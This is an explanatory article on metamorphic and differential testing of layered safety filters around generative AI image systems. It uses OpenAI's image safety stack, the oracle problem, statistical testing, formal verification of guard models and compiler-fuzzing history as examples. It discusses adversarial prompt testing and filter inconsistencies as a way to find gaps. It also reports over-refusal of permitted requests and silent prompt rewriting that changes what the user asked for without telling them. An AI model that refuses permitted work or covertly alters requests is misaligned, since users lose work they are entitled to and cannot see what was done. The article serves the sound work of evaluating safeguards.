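# Metamorphic and differential testing of layered safety filters in generative AI systems

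## The filters around a generative model and the problem of judging them

Metamorphic testing and differential testing are methods for checking software when nobody can state the correct output in advance. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program on inputs that are related in a known way and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same job and looks at where they disagree. Researchers developed both methods on conventional software such as numerical routines and compilers, and now also apply them to products built on generative models, the machine-learning systems that write text or make pictures on request.

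The company that runs a generative AI product usually puts filters and other safeguards around the model, which together make up its safety stack. A layer is one component of the stack that can block, alter or pass a request or an output. An input classifier judges a request before the model generates anything, and an output classifier judges the text or image before the user sees it. Some products also have a prompt rewriter, a language model that rewords or expands the request before the generator receives it. The layers are separate models or rules, so they may not apply the company's policy in the same way.

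### One request through ChatGPT Images

The image generator in ChatGPT is a good worked example because OpenAI publishes a "system card" for each major version, a document that describes the safeguards and reports some test results. It is also widely used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with it across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which lets developers call the model from their own programs. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists a card for version 2.6 that covers evaluations and safeguards. Two earlier cards, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), describe the safeguards layer by layer.

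Suppose a user asks for a first-aid poster showing how to bandage a bleeding knee and attaches a photograph of a knee as a reference. The request is harmless, but it involves blood and bare skin, and image filters check for both.

OpenAI calls the first layer upstream refusals. In version 2.5, a language model checks whether the request breaks policy before the image model receives it. This layer either refuses the request, so the user gets no picture, or lets it through. OpenAI does not mention passing on a score or warning with borderline requests.

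Inside the image generation system, OpenAI uses a second model, which it calls a safety reasoning model, as a monitor. The model accepts images and text, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. Before generation, it checks all the text and every image that the image tool receives, so the photograph of the knee is now checked too. Version 2.5 also analyses the uploaded image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. A photograph of a politician and the words "put him in handcuffs" are each unobjectionable, but together they may amount to a deepfake. If the monitor finds a violation in any input, generation stops.

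The generator then draws the poster. It is not a filter, but it can serve the same purpose. Version 2.0 introduced a thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools such as web search before it produces the image, and OpenAI trained this mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. On prompts that OpenAI had designed to elicit forbidden images, the ordinary instant mode produced a violating image in 685 of 3,112 cases (22.0 percent), compared with 464 of 6,944 (6.7 percent) for thinking mode. Neither count includes the effect of the filters. A generator trained this way meets the definition of a layer because it alters requests, but the finished image contains no record of the alteration.

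Last, the monitor examines the picture and either blocks it or shows it to the user. For the knee poster, this check has the most information, because the amount of blood in the picture can only be checked once it has been generated. The same model therefore acts as both input and output classifier. Using one model takes fewer resources, but the two checks may share blind spots.

To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review of conversations with human reviewers, and in some cases suspends accounts that show a persistent pattern of misuse. Because this safeguard works on a longer timescale, a tester would not discover it from any single request.

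OpenAI tested version 2.5 end to end, recording only what entered and left the whole system. With Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0 percent of the adversarial prompts led to a safe image, the stack blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. For sexual content, the stack blocked 89.1 percent of the prompts and 10.4 percent led to a safe image. For political content, it blocked 9.2 percent and 90.4 percent led to a safe image. The filters therefore seem to provide nearly all of the protection for sexual content and rather little of it for political content. The figure for blocked prompts does not separate refusals before generation from blocks on the finished image. The April card did separate the prompt layer from the image layer, and the prompt layer added 60 catches to the image layer's 598.

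Outsiders occasionally see the same information. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of refusals from gpt-image-2 with the moderation setting at "low" and included the error record. It listed the moderation stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The prompt described two women in goth make-up and leotards hosting a television aerobics class. The user was complaining about over-refusal, the blocking of a request that the policy allows, and claimed in the title that ChatGPT always succeeds where the API refuses. One complaint doesn't show how common such refusals are, but the error record identifies the layer that acted, which outside testers have to guess for most refusals.

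### The prompt rewriter and what replaced it

OpenAI's 2023 stack included a prompt rewriter, which the 2026 cards no longer list. DALL·E 3, the image model of that time, was separate from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the language model GPT-4 talked with the user and then wrote the prompt for the image model. It turned vague requests into detailed ones, which improved the pictures. The rewriting also enforced policy. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, specified attributes of people the user had not described, and replaced branded objects with generic ones. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, called this "a stealth moderation system", since a user whose prompt had been changed received a picture and no refusal.

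A rewriter complicates testing because the generator no longer receives the words the user typed. Rewriting can remove a problem or create one. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. The rewriter could have turned two phrasings of the knee poster request into quite different prompts, one with a neat plaster and the other with a dripping wound. If the output classifier had then blocked only the picture of the wound, it would have judged both pictures correctly, and the fault would have been in the rewriter.

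An output classifier could also affect generation. When it labelled an image racy (OpenAI's word for nudity and sexual content), the system sent the prompt to DALL·E 3 again with a special flag, so the user might see a second attempt in which the generator avoided whatever had triggered the classifier.

The Decoder reported that in a test with 500 prompts aimed at getting images of public figures, ChatGPT rejected 33.8 percent and the image generation component another 29.0 percent. The remaining images contained no public figures. A count of forbidden images alone would have been zero and would not have shown how much each layer contributed to that result.

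DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, which forms a picture by gradually removing noise. Its 2025 successor is autoregressive, producing an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) describes it as natively embedded in ChatGPT. Neither of the two 2026 cards lists a separate rewriter among the safety layers, but requests may still be changed. Thinking mode, by OpenAI's description, turns a basic prompt into a well-researched image, and its training to make adversarial requests safe does some of the rewriter's old job. The difference for a tester is that the rewriter produced text that a developer could log and compare with the original.

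| Stage | DALL·E 3 (2023) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | ChatGPT refusals, message classifiers, blocklists | Safety text classifiers | Policy checks by a language model |
| Rewording | ChatGPT rewrites the prompt | No separate rewriter listed; thinking mode makes adversarial requests safe | No separate rewriter listed |
| Check at the image tool, before generation | None listed | Monitor reads text and images | Monitor reads text and images; combined analysis of picture and prompt |
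| Check on the finished image | Image classifiers, including one for racy content and one for public figures | Monitor | Monitor |

OpenAI published the two 2026 cards less than five months apart, and the earlier one describes the first check as text classifiers, the later one as a language model. Any such replacement can make one layer inconsistent with the others, even if the new component is better on its own.

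### The oracle problem

The obvious way to test the layers is to compare their decisions with the correct ones. This requires a test oracle, a way to determine whether an output is correct. The oracle is trivial for a sorting program, but for a safety filter somebody has to decide whether the policy allows each request. Software engineers call the difficulty of making such decisions the oracle problem.

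Judging is difficult partly because companies write their policies in prose, which leaves borderline cases open. A rule against gore, for example, does not specify how much blood a first-aid poster may show. OpenAI counted images with nudity in a medical context among the harmful outputs of early DALL·E 3 versions, though a nursing school might well defend such images. The tests of version 2.5 include religious satire in a residual category, and two conscientious reviewers could easily disagree about it.

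In the column *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) attributes the difficulty of testing software that contains language models to four properties of these models: their outputs are open-ended, one input can have several valid responses, small changes of context matter a great deal, and the same input can produce different results on different runs. Terragni concludes that human labellers may not even agree on what "correct" looks like.

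Human review also takes a lot of labour. At 4 billion images a week, a sample of one in ten thousand is 400,000 images. Judging the request, the inputs to the image tool and the finished picture for each one would take 1.2 million human judgements. At half a minute each, that is 10,000 hours of work a week, or about 250 full-time employees. The sample would still contain few of the rare requests that matter most, and it would omit every request the stack refused, because those produce no image to sample.

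It is tempting to save money by labelling each case once and using the label for every layer. OpenAI tried something close to this in 2023. To train the racy-image classifier for DALL·E 3, the company ran users' prompts through a text moderation service and gave each image the label of its prompt. The labels turned out to be unreliable, since a prompt that the service flagged as unsafe could still produce a safe image, and the errors hurt the classifier. Checking all the training images by hand would have taken too long. OpenAI therefore brought in a Microsoft service that scores images directly, found that its yes-or-no verdicts were unreliable too, and had people verify 1,024 images in order to choose a better cut-off for the score. On images from early users, relabelling the data in this way raised the classifier's AUC from 73.9 to 81.1. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks bad images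 above good ones; 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.)

That episode matters when comparing layers because a text classifier and an image classifier assess different things about the same request. The text classifier may be right to block the words even when the image classifier would be right to pass the picture. A tester who treats every such difference as an error will report many faults that do not exist.

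In practice, companies fill the gap with another model. For the 2.0 card, OpenAI ran an automated grader with high reasoning effort and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. This reduces random errors but does much less about errors the grader makes every time, and the 2.5 card warns that automated policy labels may contain errors. The method is also somewhat circular, because a grader that decides whether an image violates policy is itself a safety classifier. If the grader and the monitor miss the same kind of image, that image counts as a safe output in the results.

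### Testing without the right answer

Computer scientists faced the oracle problem long before generative models existed. In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle for programs whose results nobody can check directly. A pseudo-oracle is a second program, written independently to the same specification, whose output the tester compares with that of the first. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. That same year William McKeeman, who was testing C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation, named differential testing and wrote its standard description.

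The usual illustration of metamorphic testing is a program that computes the sine of a number. Take x = 1.234. Few people know what sin 1.234 is to a hundred digits, so they cannot tell whether the program's answer is right. They do know from trigonometry that

sin x = sin(π − x)

for every x. The tester therefore runs the program on 1.234, which is the source input, and again on π − 1.234, or about 1.908, which is the follow-up input. The two answers should agree apart from rounding. If the program returns 0.944 for one and 0.910 for the other, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester has found a failure without ever knowing the true value. (A program that returned zero for everything would pass.)

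The rule about the sine is a metamorphic relation, a rule stating how outputs must relate when inputs stand in a known relation. Terragni writes the general form as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ: whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds, the output relation Rₒ must hold as well. For a program f with source input x and follow-up input x′, this becomes

Rᵢ(x, x′) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x), f(x′)).

A pair of runs in which Rᵢ holds and Rₒ fails is a violation.

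For a safety stack, let f(x) be the decision on request x, either "allow" or "block". The simplest input relation is that x′ says the same as x in other words, and the matching output relation is f(x) = f(x′). The source input might be "a first-aid poster that shows how to bandage a bleeding knee" and the follow-up "a poster teaching first aid: putting a bandage on a knee that bleeds". If the stack allows one request and blocks the other, it has violated the relation. The tester only has to judge that the policy treats both wordings the same, which is a much weaker judgement than deciding how much blood the policy permits.

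A metamorphic relation doesn't have to require identical outputs. If a stack blocks a request, it should also block the same request with a second forbidden element added, so a change from "block" to "allow" would be a violation, but the reverse change would not. Other metamorphic relations require the output to change. Terragni gives an example for programs that extract relationships between people or things from a text, where swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relationship should reverse the predicted relationship.

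Metamorphic testing is attractive because, once someone has thought of a relation, a computer can generate as many test pairs as the budget allows, without labels. Terragni's research group collected 191 relations for language tasks from a review of 1,024 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. However, a paraphrase can unintentionally change the meaning, so some violations are false alarms.

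Differential testing changes the system and keeps the input fixed. Suppose a tester gives the request for the knee poster to two input classifiers, A and B, that are supposed to enforce the same policy. If A allows it and B blocks it, they cannot both be right, so the tester again knows that something deserves a look without having to judge the poster. The two systems may be products of rival companies, successive versions of one product, or two layers of one stack. In ChatGPT Images, for example, the upstream check and the monitor both read the text of the request, so a developer with access to both could record every prompt on which they disagree.

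OpenAI's comparison of versions 2.5 and 2.0 comes close to differential testing. It used McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results that uses only the cases where two systems differ, and found no statistically significant differences in the share of unsafe images shown. Similar totals can still hide many individual changes, with some prompts newly blocked and others newly let through. A differential tester would want the list of those prompts more than the total.

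Layered filters can hide errors from both methods. Suppose the upstream check passes one wording of a harmful request and refuses another, and the monitor later blocks the picture generated from the first. The user sees no picture either way, so an end-to-end test that records only whether a picture appeared misses the upstream check's inconsistency. This is a masked fault, an error in one layer that a later layer corrects. It does no harm until somebody replaces the later layer. A joint miss is worse, because every layer lets the harmful case through in every wording. No two decisions differ, so neither method has a discrepancy to report. Other inconsistencies are open disagreements, which a tester can see from outside the stack. Some are faults, while others only reflect that the layers do different jobs. This raises the question of which inconsistencies between layers metamorphic and differential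 testing can reveal.

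## What a violation or a disagreement proves

A violation is evidence of a fault only if the policy required the two decisions to satisfy the relation, so a tester has to state exactly what the relation requires and which inputs it covers.

### A condition on two runs

One can also write the rule Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ as a set, which makes room for more than two runs. Let X be the set of possible requests and Y the set of possible decisions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation over n inputs, where n is at least 2, as a set

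R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ

of acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs. For two runs with outputs y and y′, the paraphrase relation becomes

R = {(x, x′, y, y′) : if x and x′ have the same meaning, then y = y′}.

The stack f passes the test if (x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) belongs to R. If the two requests differ in meaning, R's precondition is false, so any pair of decisions passes and the test proves nothing.

Programmers often write assertions into their code, which are conditions that must hold in every run. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, point out that a metamorphic relation connects different runs. One picture can refute the assertion "No picture shows a real politician in handcuffs." A single "block" can't refute the paraphrase relation, because the stack might block every paraphrase too.

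In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, a safety property states that some bad event never happens. (This use of "safety" has nothing to do with harmful content.) One finite run is enough to refute a safety property, whereas a k-safety property is one that k runs together can refute. K-safety properties belong to a wider class called hyperproperties, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined in 2008. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) counts requirements about robustness and the flow of secret information as hyperproperties, because nobody can judge them from individual runs.

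Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, illustrate the difference with a bank's credit-screening model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is an ordinary safety property. The requirement that a rejected applicant stay rejected when their income falls is a 2-safety property, and so is the paraphrase relation. Their tool, Nomos, lets a user specify a condition on the inputs, code that calls the model k times, and a condition on the outputs. It then generates a program that tries random inputs and reports every failure. They checked 52 properties across eight models, counting a property once for each model, and found violations of 33.

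In a k-safety property, k is only the number of runs needed to refute the property. Confirming a 2-safety property would require testing every pair of inputs that the relation covers, and a safety stack accepts far too many possible requests for that.

### When a violation proves a fault

Write g(x) for the decision that the policy requires on request x. Nobody may know g(x), but suppose the tester knows that g(x) = g(x′). If the stack decided both requests correctly, then

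f(x) = g(x) = g(x′) = f(x′),

and there would be no violation. If f(x) and f(x′) differ, at least one of them must therefore be wrong. A program that computes sines may get both answers wrong, but a stack with only two possible decisions has got exactly one wrong.

A violation means that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it isn't enough to tell which. If the stack allows "bandage a bleeding knee" and blocks "putting a bandage on a knee that bleeds", the block may be an over-refusal, or the policy may forbid both requests and the stack missed the first. These faults need opposite fixes. Testing more paraphrases doesn't settle this, because if the stack allows nine out of ten, all nine may be misses.

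Violations put a lower bound on the error rate. Each violating pair contains one wrong decision, and each passing pair contains none or two. If 10 percent of valid pairs are violations, at least 5 percent of the decisions in the test are wrong. The upper bound is 95 percent, which occurs if both decisions in every passing pair are wrong.

All of this depends on g(x) = g(x′), which can fail in two ways. First, the policy may not require the relation. For example, a nudity policy treats knees and breasts differently, so a tester can't assume that replacing one body part with another leaves the verdict unchanged. Second, the relation may hold for one type of output but not another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, where changing "good" to "excellent" should not change the label. If the program gave stars instead, the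 same change could rightly raise the rating.

The relation may also be sound while the follow-up input is invalid. A paraphrasing model might turn the knee poster into "a poster of a bleeding knee", which drops both the bandage and the first-aid purpose. The stack could then correctly allow the original and block the new version. Segura and colleagues note that a relation may have preconditions that restrict the source inputs. Nomos checks such conditions automatically. For example, one test raises a person's number of felonies and discards the case if the result exceeds 20. No simple rule can check the precondition that two prompts have the same meaning under the policy.

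In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) propose asking, for any oracle, what one would point to in order to defend its verdict. For a paraphrase test of a safety stack, the tester should be able to point to the policy. This is harder when a language model invented the metamorphic relation. In one study that Zheng and colleagues review, ChatGPT proposed correct relations for nine systems, but a large share of its proposals were vague, unjustifiable or incorrect.

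### The classifier that always answers "safe"

An input classifier that gives every request the same label, whether "safe" or "unsafe", passes every paraphrase test. It also passes tests that add spelling mistakes, translate the request or change its format, because all of these tests check invariance relations, which require the label to stay the same. Its flip rate, the share of meaning-preserving changes after which the label differs, is zero.

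A bad model can also satisfy a relation with an inequality. One property that Christakis and colleagues tested requires that a person's predicted risk of reoffending not fall when their number of felonies rises. A model that rated everybody "medium" would satisfy it. Another property requires a simulated moon lander to land safely at least as often when lower ground gives it more time to land, and a lander that crashed every time would satisfy that too.

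A broad enough invariance relation is even worse, because only a constant classifier can satisfy it. Suppose a tester requires the verdict to stay the same whenever one word is changed, added or deleted. A series of such edits can turn the request for the first-aid poster into a request for a picture of a mutilated body, so both must get the same verdict. The same argument applies to requests that are "close in meaning", since many small differences add up to a large one. Some automated checks accept a paraphrase when its similarity score exceeds a cut-off. The score measures closeness, so these checks can accept a pair in which the policy allows one request and prohibits the other.

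Invariance relations therefore need to be paired with relations that require the verdict to change. For example, the source might be a request for a poster about bandaging a knee, and the follow-up a request for a poster that presents the same injury as gory entertainment, with the requirement that f(x) ≠ f(x′). A classifier that always allows or always blocks fails this test. A crude filter that blocks any request containing "blood" or "bleeding" could pass it, but would fail an invariance test that paraphrases "bleeding knee" as "cut knee".

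The partner relations, however, require the tester to know more. If the tester knows that exactly one of the two requests is forbidden, and that the gory one is worse, then the tester knows the correct decision on both. The pair is then just two ordinary labelled tests, and the oracle problem returns. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing requests far from the policy boundary, where people readily agree. If a classifier returns a score before applying its cut-off, a tester can also require the gory version to score strictly higher, without knowing where the boundary lies. A classifier that gives every request the same score fails that test too, but outsiders seldom see the scores.

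Invariance relations let testers turn a few labels into many labelled tests. Once a person has labelled one clearly forbidden request, the same label applies to every valid paraphrase of it. A hundred paraphrases then provide a hundred labelled tests, and a classifier that always returned "safe" would fail them all.

### Two systems and two policies

Differential testing rests on a similar argument. Let gA(x) and gB(x) be the decisions that the policies of systems A and B require for input x. If gA(x) = gB(x) and the systems disagree, exactly one system is wrong. If gA(x) ≠ gB(x) and the systems agree, one of them is also wrong, because each should have followed its own policy.

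Suppose company A allows nude figures in life-drawing lessons and company B forbids all nudity. A request for such a figure should produce a disagreement between their filters. The tester would be wrong to count that disagreement as a fault in either filter, or to count an "allow" from both as a success. Like a metamorphic relation, the comparison needs a precondition, which is that both policies allow the request or both forbid it. Differences in settings raise the same issue. The forum user who complained about the aerobics picture compared an API call with the moderation setting at "low" to ChatGPT, and the complaint does not establish that OpenAI intends the two to apply identical rules.

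Where the two policies overlap, each disagreement means that one system is wrong, so the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If A and B disagree on 12 percent of these requests, at least one of them has an error rate of at least 6 percent. Even if they always agree, both may be wrong. This is more likely when they have learned from the same data, which a later section examines with measurements.

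Mughal and Bilal judge a second system mainly by its independence. They rank an independently developed reference highest, then a comparison among existing programs, and last a consensus among several programs written by one language model. This ranking is conceptual and isn't based on measured error rates. An earlier version of the same product is a convenient reference, but it inherits old mistakes, and the company may have changed its policy between releases. A newly blocked request shows that the system's behavior changed, but the change may have been intended.

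Two layers of one stack normally enforce a single policy, but an input text classifier and an output image classifier can correctly reach different verdicts on the same request. If the output classifier blocks the knee poster because the generator added a severed foot, the input classifier was right to pass the request. If the user explicitly asked for the severed foot, and the policy forbids both the request and the picture, the input classifier should have blocked the request. Comparing the layers is therefore useful only for content that the request states explicitly.

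### Systems that answer at random

We have so far treated f(x) as a fixed decision, but a stack built on language models may decide the same request differently on different runs. Zheng and colleagues note that outputs can vary even when the model always picks its most probable next word, because hardware and implementations differ.

Suppose a stack refuses each of two equivalent prompts with probability 0.9, independently on each run. A tester who runs each prompt once gets different answers with probability

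0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

In 18 percent of such pairs there appears to be a violation, although the stack treats the two prompts exactly alike. Whether this is a fault depends on the requirement. If the policy requires the correct decision on every run, each pair with an apparent violation contains a wrong decision. If it requires equivalent prompts to be refused equally often, there is no fault and the apparent violations are false alarms.

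Now suppose that the rewording lowers the stack's probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.8. The two prompts then get different answers in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 percent of pairs. But the reworded prompt is also less stable. Two runs of it differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for two runs of the original. These rates average 25 percent, so the rewording accounts for only one percentage point of the 26. In general, for refusal probabilities p and q, the extra disagreement is (p − q)². A tester who reports flip rates from single runs should at least run the original prompts twice and also report how often those two runs differ.

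"Both prompts have the same refusal rate" is not a k-safety property for any k, because any finite record of refusals could have come from equal rates. A tester can only show that equal rates are improbable. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, similarly notes that a statistical oracle cannot determine whether a single test case passed.

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer introduced statistical metamorphic testing for this purpose in 2007. Yoo's *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* describes the procedure. The tester runs the program N times on a source input and N times on a follow-up input, then applies a hypothesis test to the claim that both samples have the same mean. If the test rejects the claim, the program is probably but not certainly faulty. Yoo used the method on a program that chooses which features to include in the next version of a piece of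 software. Reordering the candidate features should not change the quality of the choice, so the two sets of scores should be similar. For a safety stack, the tester can record each refusal as 1 and each acceptance as 0, so that the mean is the refusal rate.

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference and on two kinds of error. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and the power is the chance of detecting one that does. With the usual choices of 5 percent and 80 percent, the number of runs needed per prompt to tell 0.9 from 0.8 is about

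n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196,

or roughly 200. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. Telling 0.9 from 0.85 takes about 680 runs per prompt.

A campaign with 1,000 prompt pairs would need about 400,000 requests at 200 runs per prompt. Testing each pair at the 5 percent level would also produce about 50 false reports if no real differences existed. Holding the chance of any false report across the campaign to 5 percent requires a much stricter level for each pair, which raises the number of runs to about 600 per prompt. Testers who cannot make that many requests may do better to run every pair a few times and then run only the suspicious pairs many times, provided they use fresh runs for the second stage.

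In a companion paper, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (2007), Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues controlled both kinds of error at once. They allowed each test an error probability of one third, repeated it 501 times and took the majority verdict. This brought the chance of a wrong decision below 3 in 100,000 for differences above a stated size. They also compared a random program with a trusted "golden" implementation, which amounts to differential testing. A stable result required at least about 250,000 program runs.

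To measure how many faults the method finds, Guderlei and colleagues made many copies of two programs and put a small deliberate error into each copy. On the first program, the statistical tests found almost 95 percent of the errors that a direct comparison with the original revealed. On the second, which draws random mosaics, they found only 47 percent of the errors that showed up when the random numbers were held fixed. Guderlei and colleagues attribute the lower rate to having reduced each mosaic to four numbers. Recording a generated picture only as "refused" or "not refused" discards even more information.

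The calculations assume that runs are independent and that the refusal probability stays the same. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that vary because the program is random from tests that vary because its state changes, and its statistical framework excludes the second kind. A commercial safety stack may well change state during testing. OpenAI reviews accounts for persistent misuse, so the two-hundredth forbidden request from one account might get a different response than the first, and the company may update a filter partway through the tests. Alternating the two prompts, rather than finishing one before starting the other, at least spreads such changes evenly over both.

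A tester can also repeat a test across many follow-up inputs instead of running one input many times. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) starts from one tax return, generates altered versions, and tests statistically whether the probability of passing exceeds a chosen bound. If 59 randomly drawn follow-ups all pass, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the follow-ups from that generator would pass. Up to 5 percent could still fail, and those may include the wording an attacker is looking for.

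### How many flagged pairs are faults

Invalid pairs and misread outputs can make up most of the violations a campaign reports, even when both are fairly rare. Suppose a tester generates 10,000 pairs of paraphrases for a stack that gives the same answer on every run, and an automated judge flags each pair for which the decision changed. The tester needs a judge because many systems refuse in free text, or answer a harmless version of the question without saying so. The following shares are invented, and the section on controlled experiments gives measured ones.

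Of the 10,000 pairs, 1,000 are invalid because the paraphrase altered the meaning. The stack rightly changes its verdict in 30 percent of these, which gives 300 real changes that are not faults. Among the 9,000 valid pairs, 2 percent, or 180, are true faults. The judge flags all 480 real changes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,520 pairs, or about 95. The 180 faults are therefore 31 percent of the roughly 575 flagged pairs.

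| Scenario | Pairs flagged | True faults | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 575 | 180 | 31% |
| Judge makes no errors | 480 | 180 | 38% |
| Half of the invalid pairs removed beforehand | 422 | 180 | 43% |
| All invalid pairs removed beforehand | 268 | 180 | 67% |
| Faults in 0.5% of valid pairs instead of 2% | 442 | 45 | 10% |

With these numbers, removing half of the invalid pairs helps more than perfecting the judge. The last row describes a stack with fewer faults. False alarms stay almost constant as faults become rarer, so a violation becomes weaker evidence of a fault. Two stacks tested with the same tools can therefore have similar rates of flagged pairs (5.8 and 4.4 percent here) even though one has four times as many faults.

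A share of 31 percent is still useful for finding faults. Someone who inspected pairs at random would find a fault in 1.8 percent of them, so a flagged pair is about 17 times as likely to contain one. But a tester who published 5.8 percent as the rate of inconsistency would overstate the true rate by a factor of nearly three.

### Formal verification of guard models

Testing examines some inputs, while formal verification tries to prove a statement about all inputs in a region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to formally verify guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

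Text is awkward for such proofs. In image recognition one can ask about all pictures whose pixels differ slightly from a given picture, but there is no comparable neighbourhood of a sentence. Kezins and colleagues therefore looked at the last step of the classifier. By then the model has turned the whole prompt into a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d). The final layer multiplies these by weights, adds a constant b and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

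f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The classifier calls the prompt harmful if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Since σ always rises with z, the lowest score in a box-shaped region is at the corner with the lower limit of each coordinate that has a positive weight and the upper limit of each coordinate that has a negative weight. If that corner scores above τ, so does every other point in the box.

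For example, suppose there are two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, b = 0 and τ = 0.5. In the box where x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the worst corner is (1, 1), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73. This proves that every point in the box scores above τ. If x₁ can go down to 0, the worst corner is (0, 1), where z = −1 and the score is 0.27, so that corner is a counterexample.

Kezins and colleagues built either one large box or several smaller ones around the number lists of 10,000 toxic texts from a public dataset. Every box for all three models yielded counterexamples. A counterexample is a point in a box, and nobody can translate it back into a prompt, so it need not correspond to anything a user could type. However, some of the toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The single large box encloses all the texts, including these failures, so an ordinary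 test on the 10,000 texts would have been enough to show that it contained counterexamples.

They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the toxic texts and calculated how much of the probability lay above the threshold, which was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, so they apply to real prompts only as far as the fit is good.

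Even a successful proof would cover only the final layer, not the much larger part of the model that turns words into numbers, where a paraphrase could have its effect. The proof would hold for an unseen paraphrase only if that paraphrase's numbers fell inside the region. In a check with 100 toxic texts not used to draw the box that formed Llama's single region, only 23 percent fell inside it. Categories of harm missing from the original texts, such as help with self-harm, have no region.

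The property also differs from a metamorphic relation. "Every point in this region scores above τ" is an ordinary safety property that one run can refute, and defining the region requires labelled examples of harm. The classifier that always answers "safe" would fail, but one that always answered "harmful" would pass for every region, because Kezins and colleagues define no region of harmless prompts. For example, lowering the BERT model's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the Gaussian figure from 55 to 100 percent, but the model then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts in the evaluation set.

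## Bug-finding campaigns on compilers

Metamorphic and differential testing have exposed hundreds of faults in compilers. Compilers suit both methods because several teams write them for the same language, following the same published standard. When a C program has only one meaning under the standard but behaves differently when compiled by two compilers, the tester can usually cut it down to a few lines, which the compilers' developers can check against the standard.

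A compiler also has something like layers, a series of passes that each rewrite the program for the next. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang et al., 2019) distinguishes a fault, which is any incorrect step inside the compiler, from a miscompilation, in which the finished program can produce a result that the source code does not permit. If one pass garbles some code and a later pass deletes that code as useless, the fault is masked and there is no miscompilation.

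### Random programs and several compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Their paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, extended differential testing, a method McKeeman had named.

Csmith generates random C programs from the top down. At each point it picks at random among the constructs that C's grammar allows there, such as a loop or a function call, and creates variables and functions as it needs them. Each program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each result and compares the checksums. The tester doesn't know the correct checksum, but with three or more compilers can provisionally attribute a mismatch to the compiler in the minority.

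The hard part is generating programs that have only one meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything. One is signed overflow, which occurs when a program adds 1 to the largest value an integer variable can hold, usually 2,147,483,647. Suppose a test program checks whether x + 1 > x when x has that value. One compiler may assume that overflow never happens and treat the comparison as true, while another may generate code that performs the addition, gets a large negative number and finds the comparison false. Both compilers conform to the standard, so the disagreement is a false alarm. The standard also describes 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options, for example in the order it evaluates a function's arguments.

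Csmith rules out some of these problems by restricting the code it generates, for example by never generating recursive functions. For others, it analyses the program as it grows, tracking which variables a pointer might refer to and which memory a function might change. If a new fragment could make the program ambiguous, Csmith discards it and tries another. It also wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check for overflow at run time. These precautions account for most of the complexity in its 40,000 lines of code.

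Even a valid program's results can legitimately differ between compilers, because the standard leaves some choices to each compiler, such as how many bits an integer has. Yang and colleagues therefore compared compilers only within groups that make the same choices.

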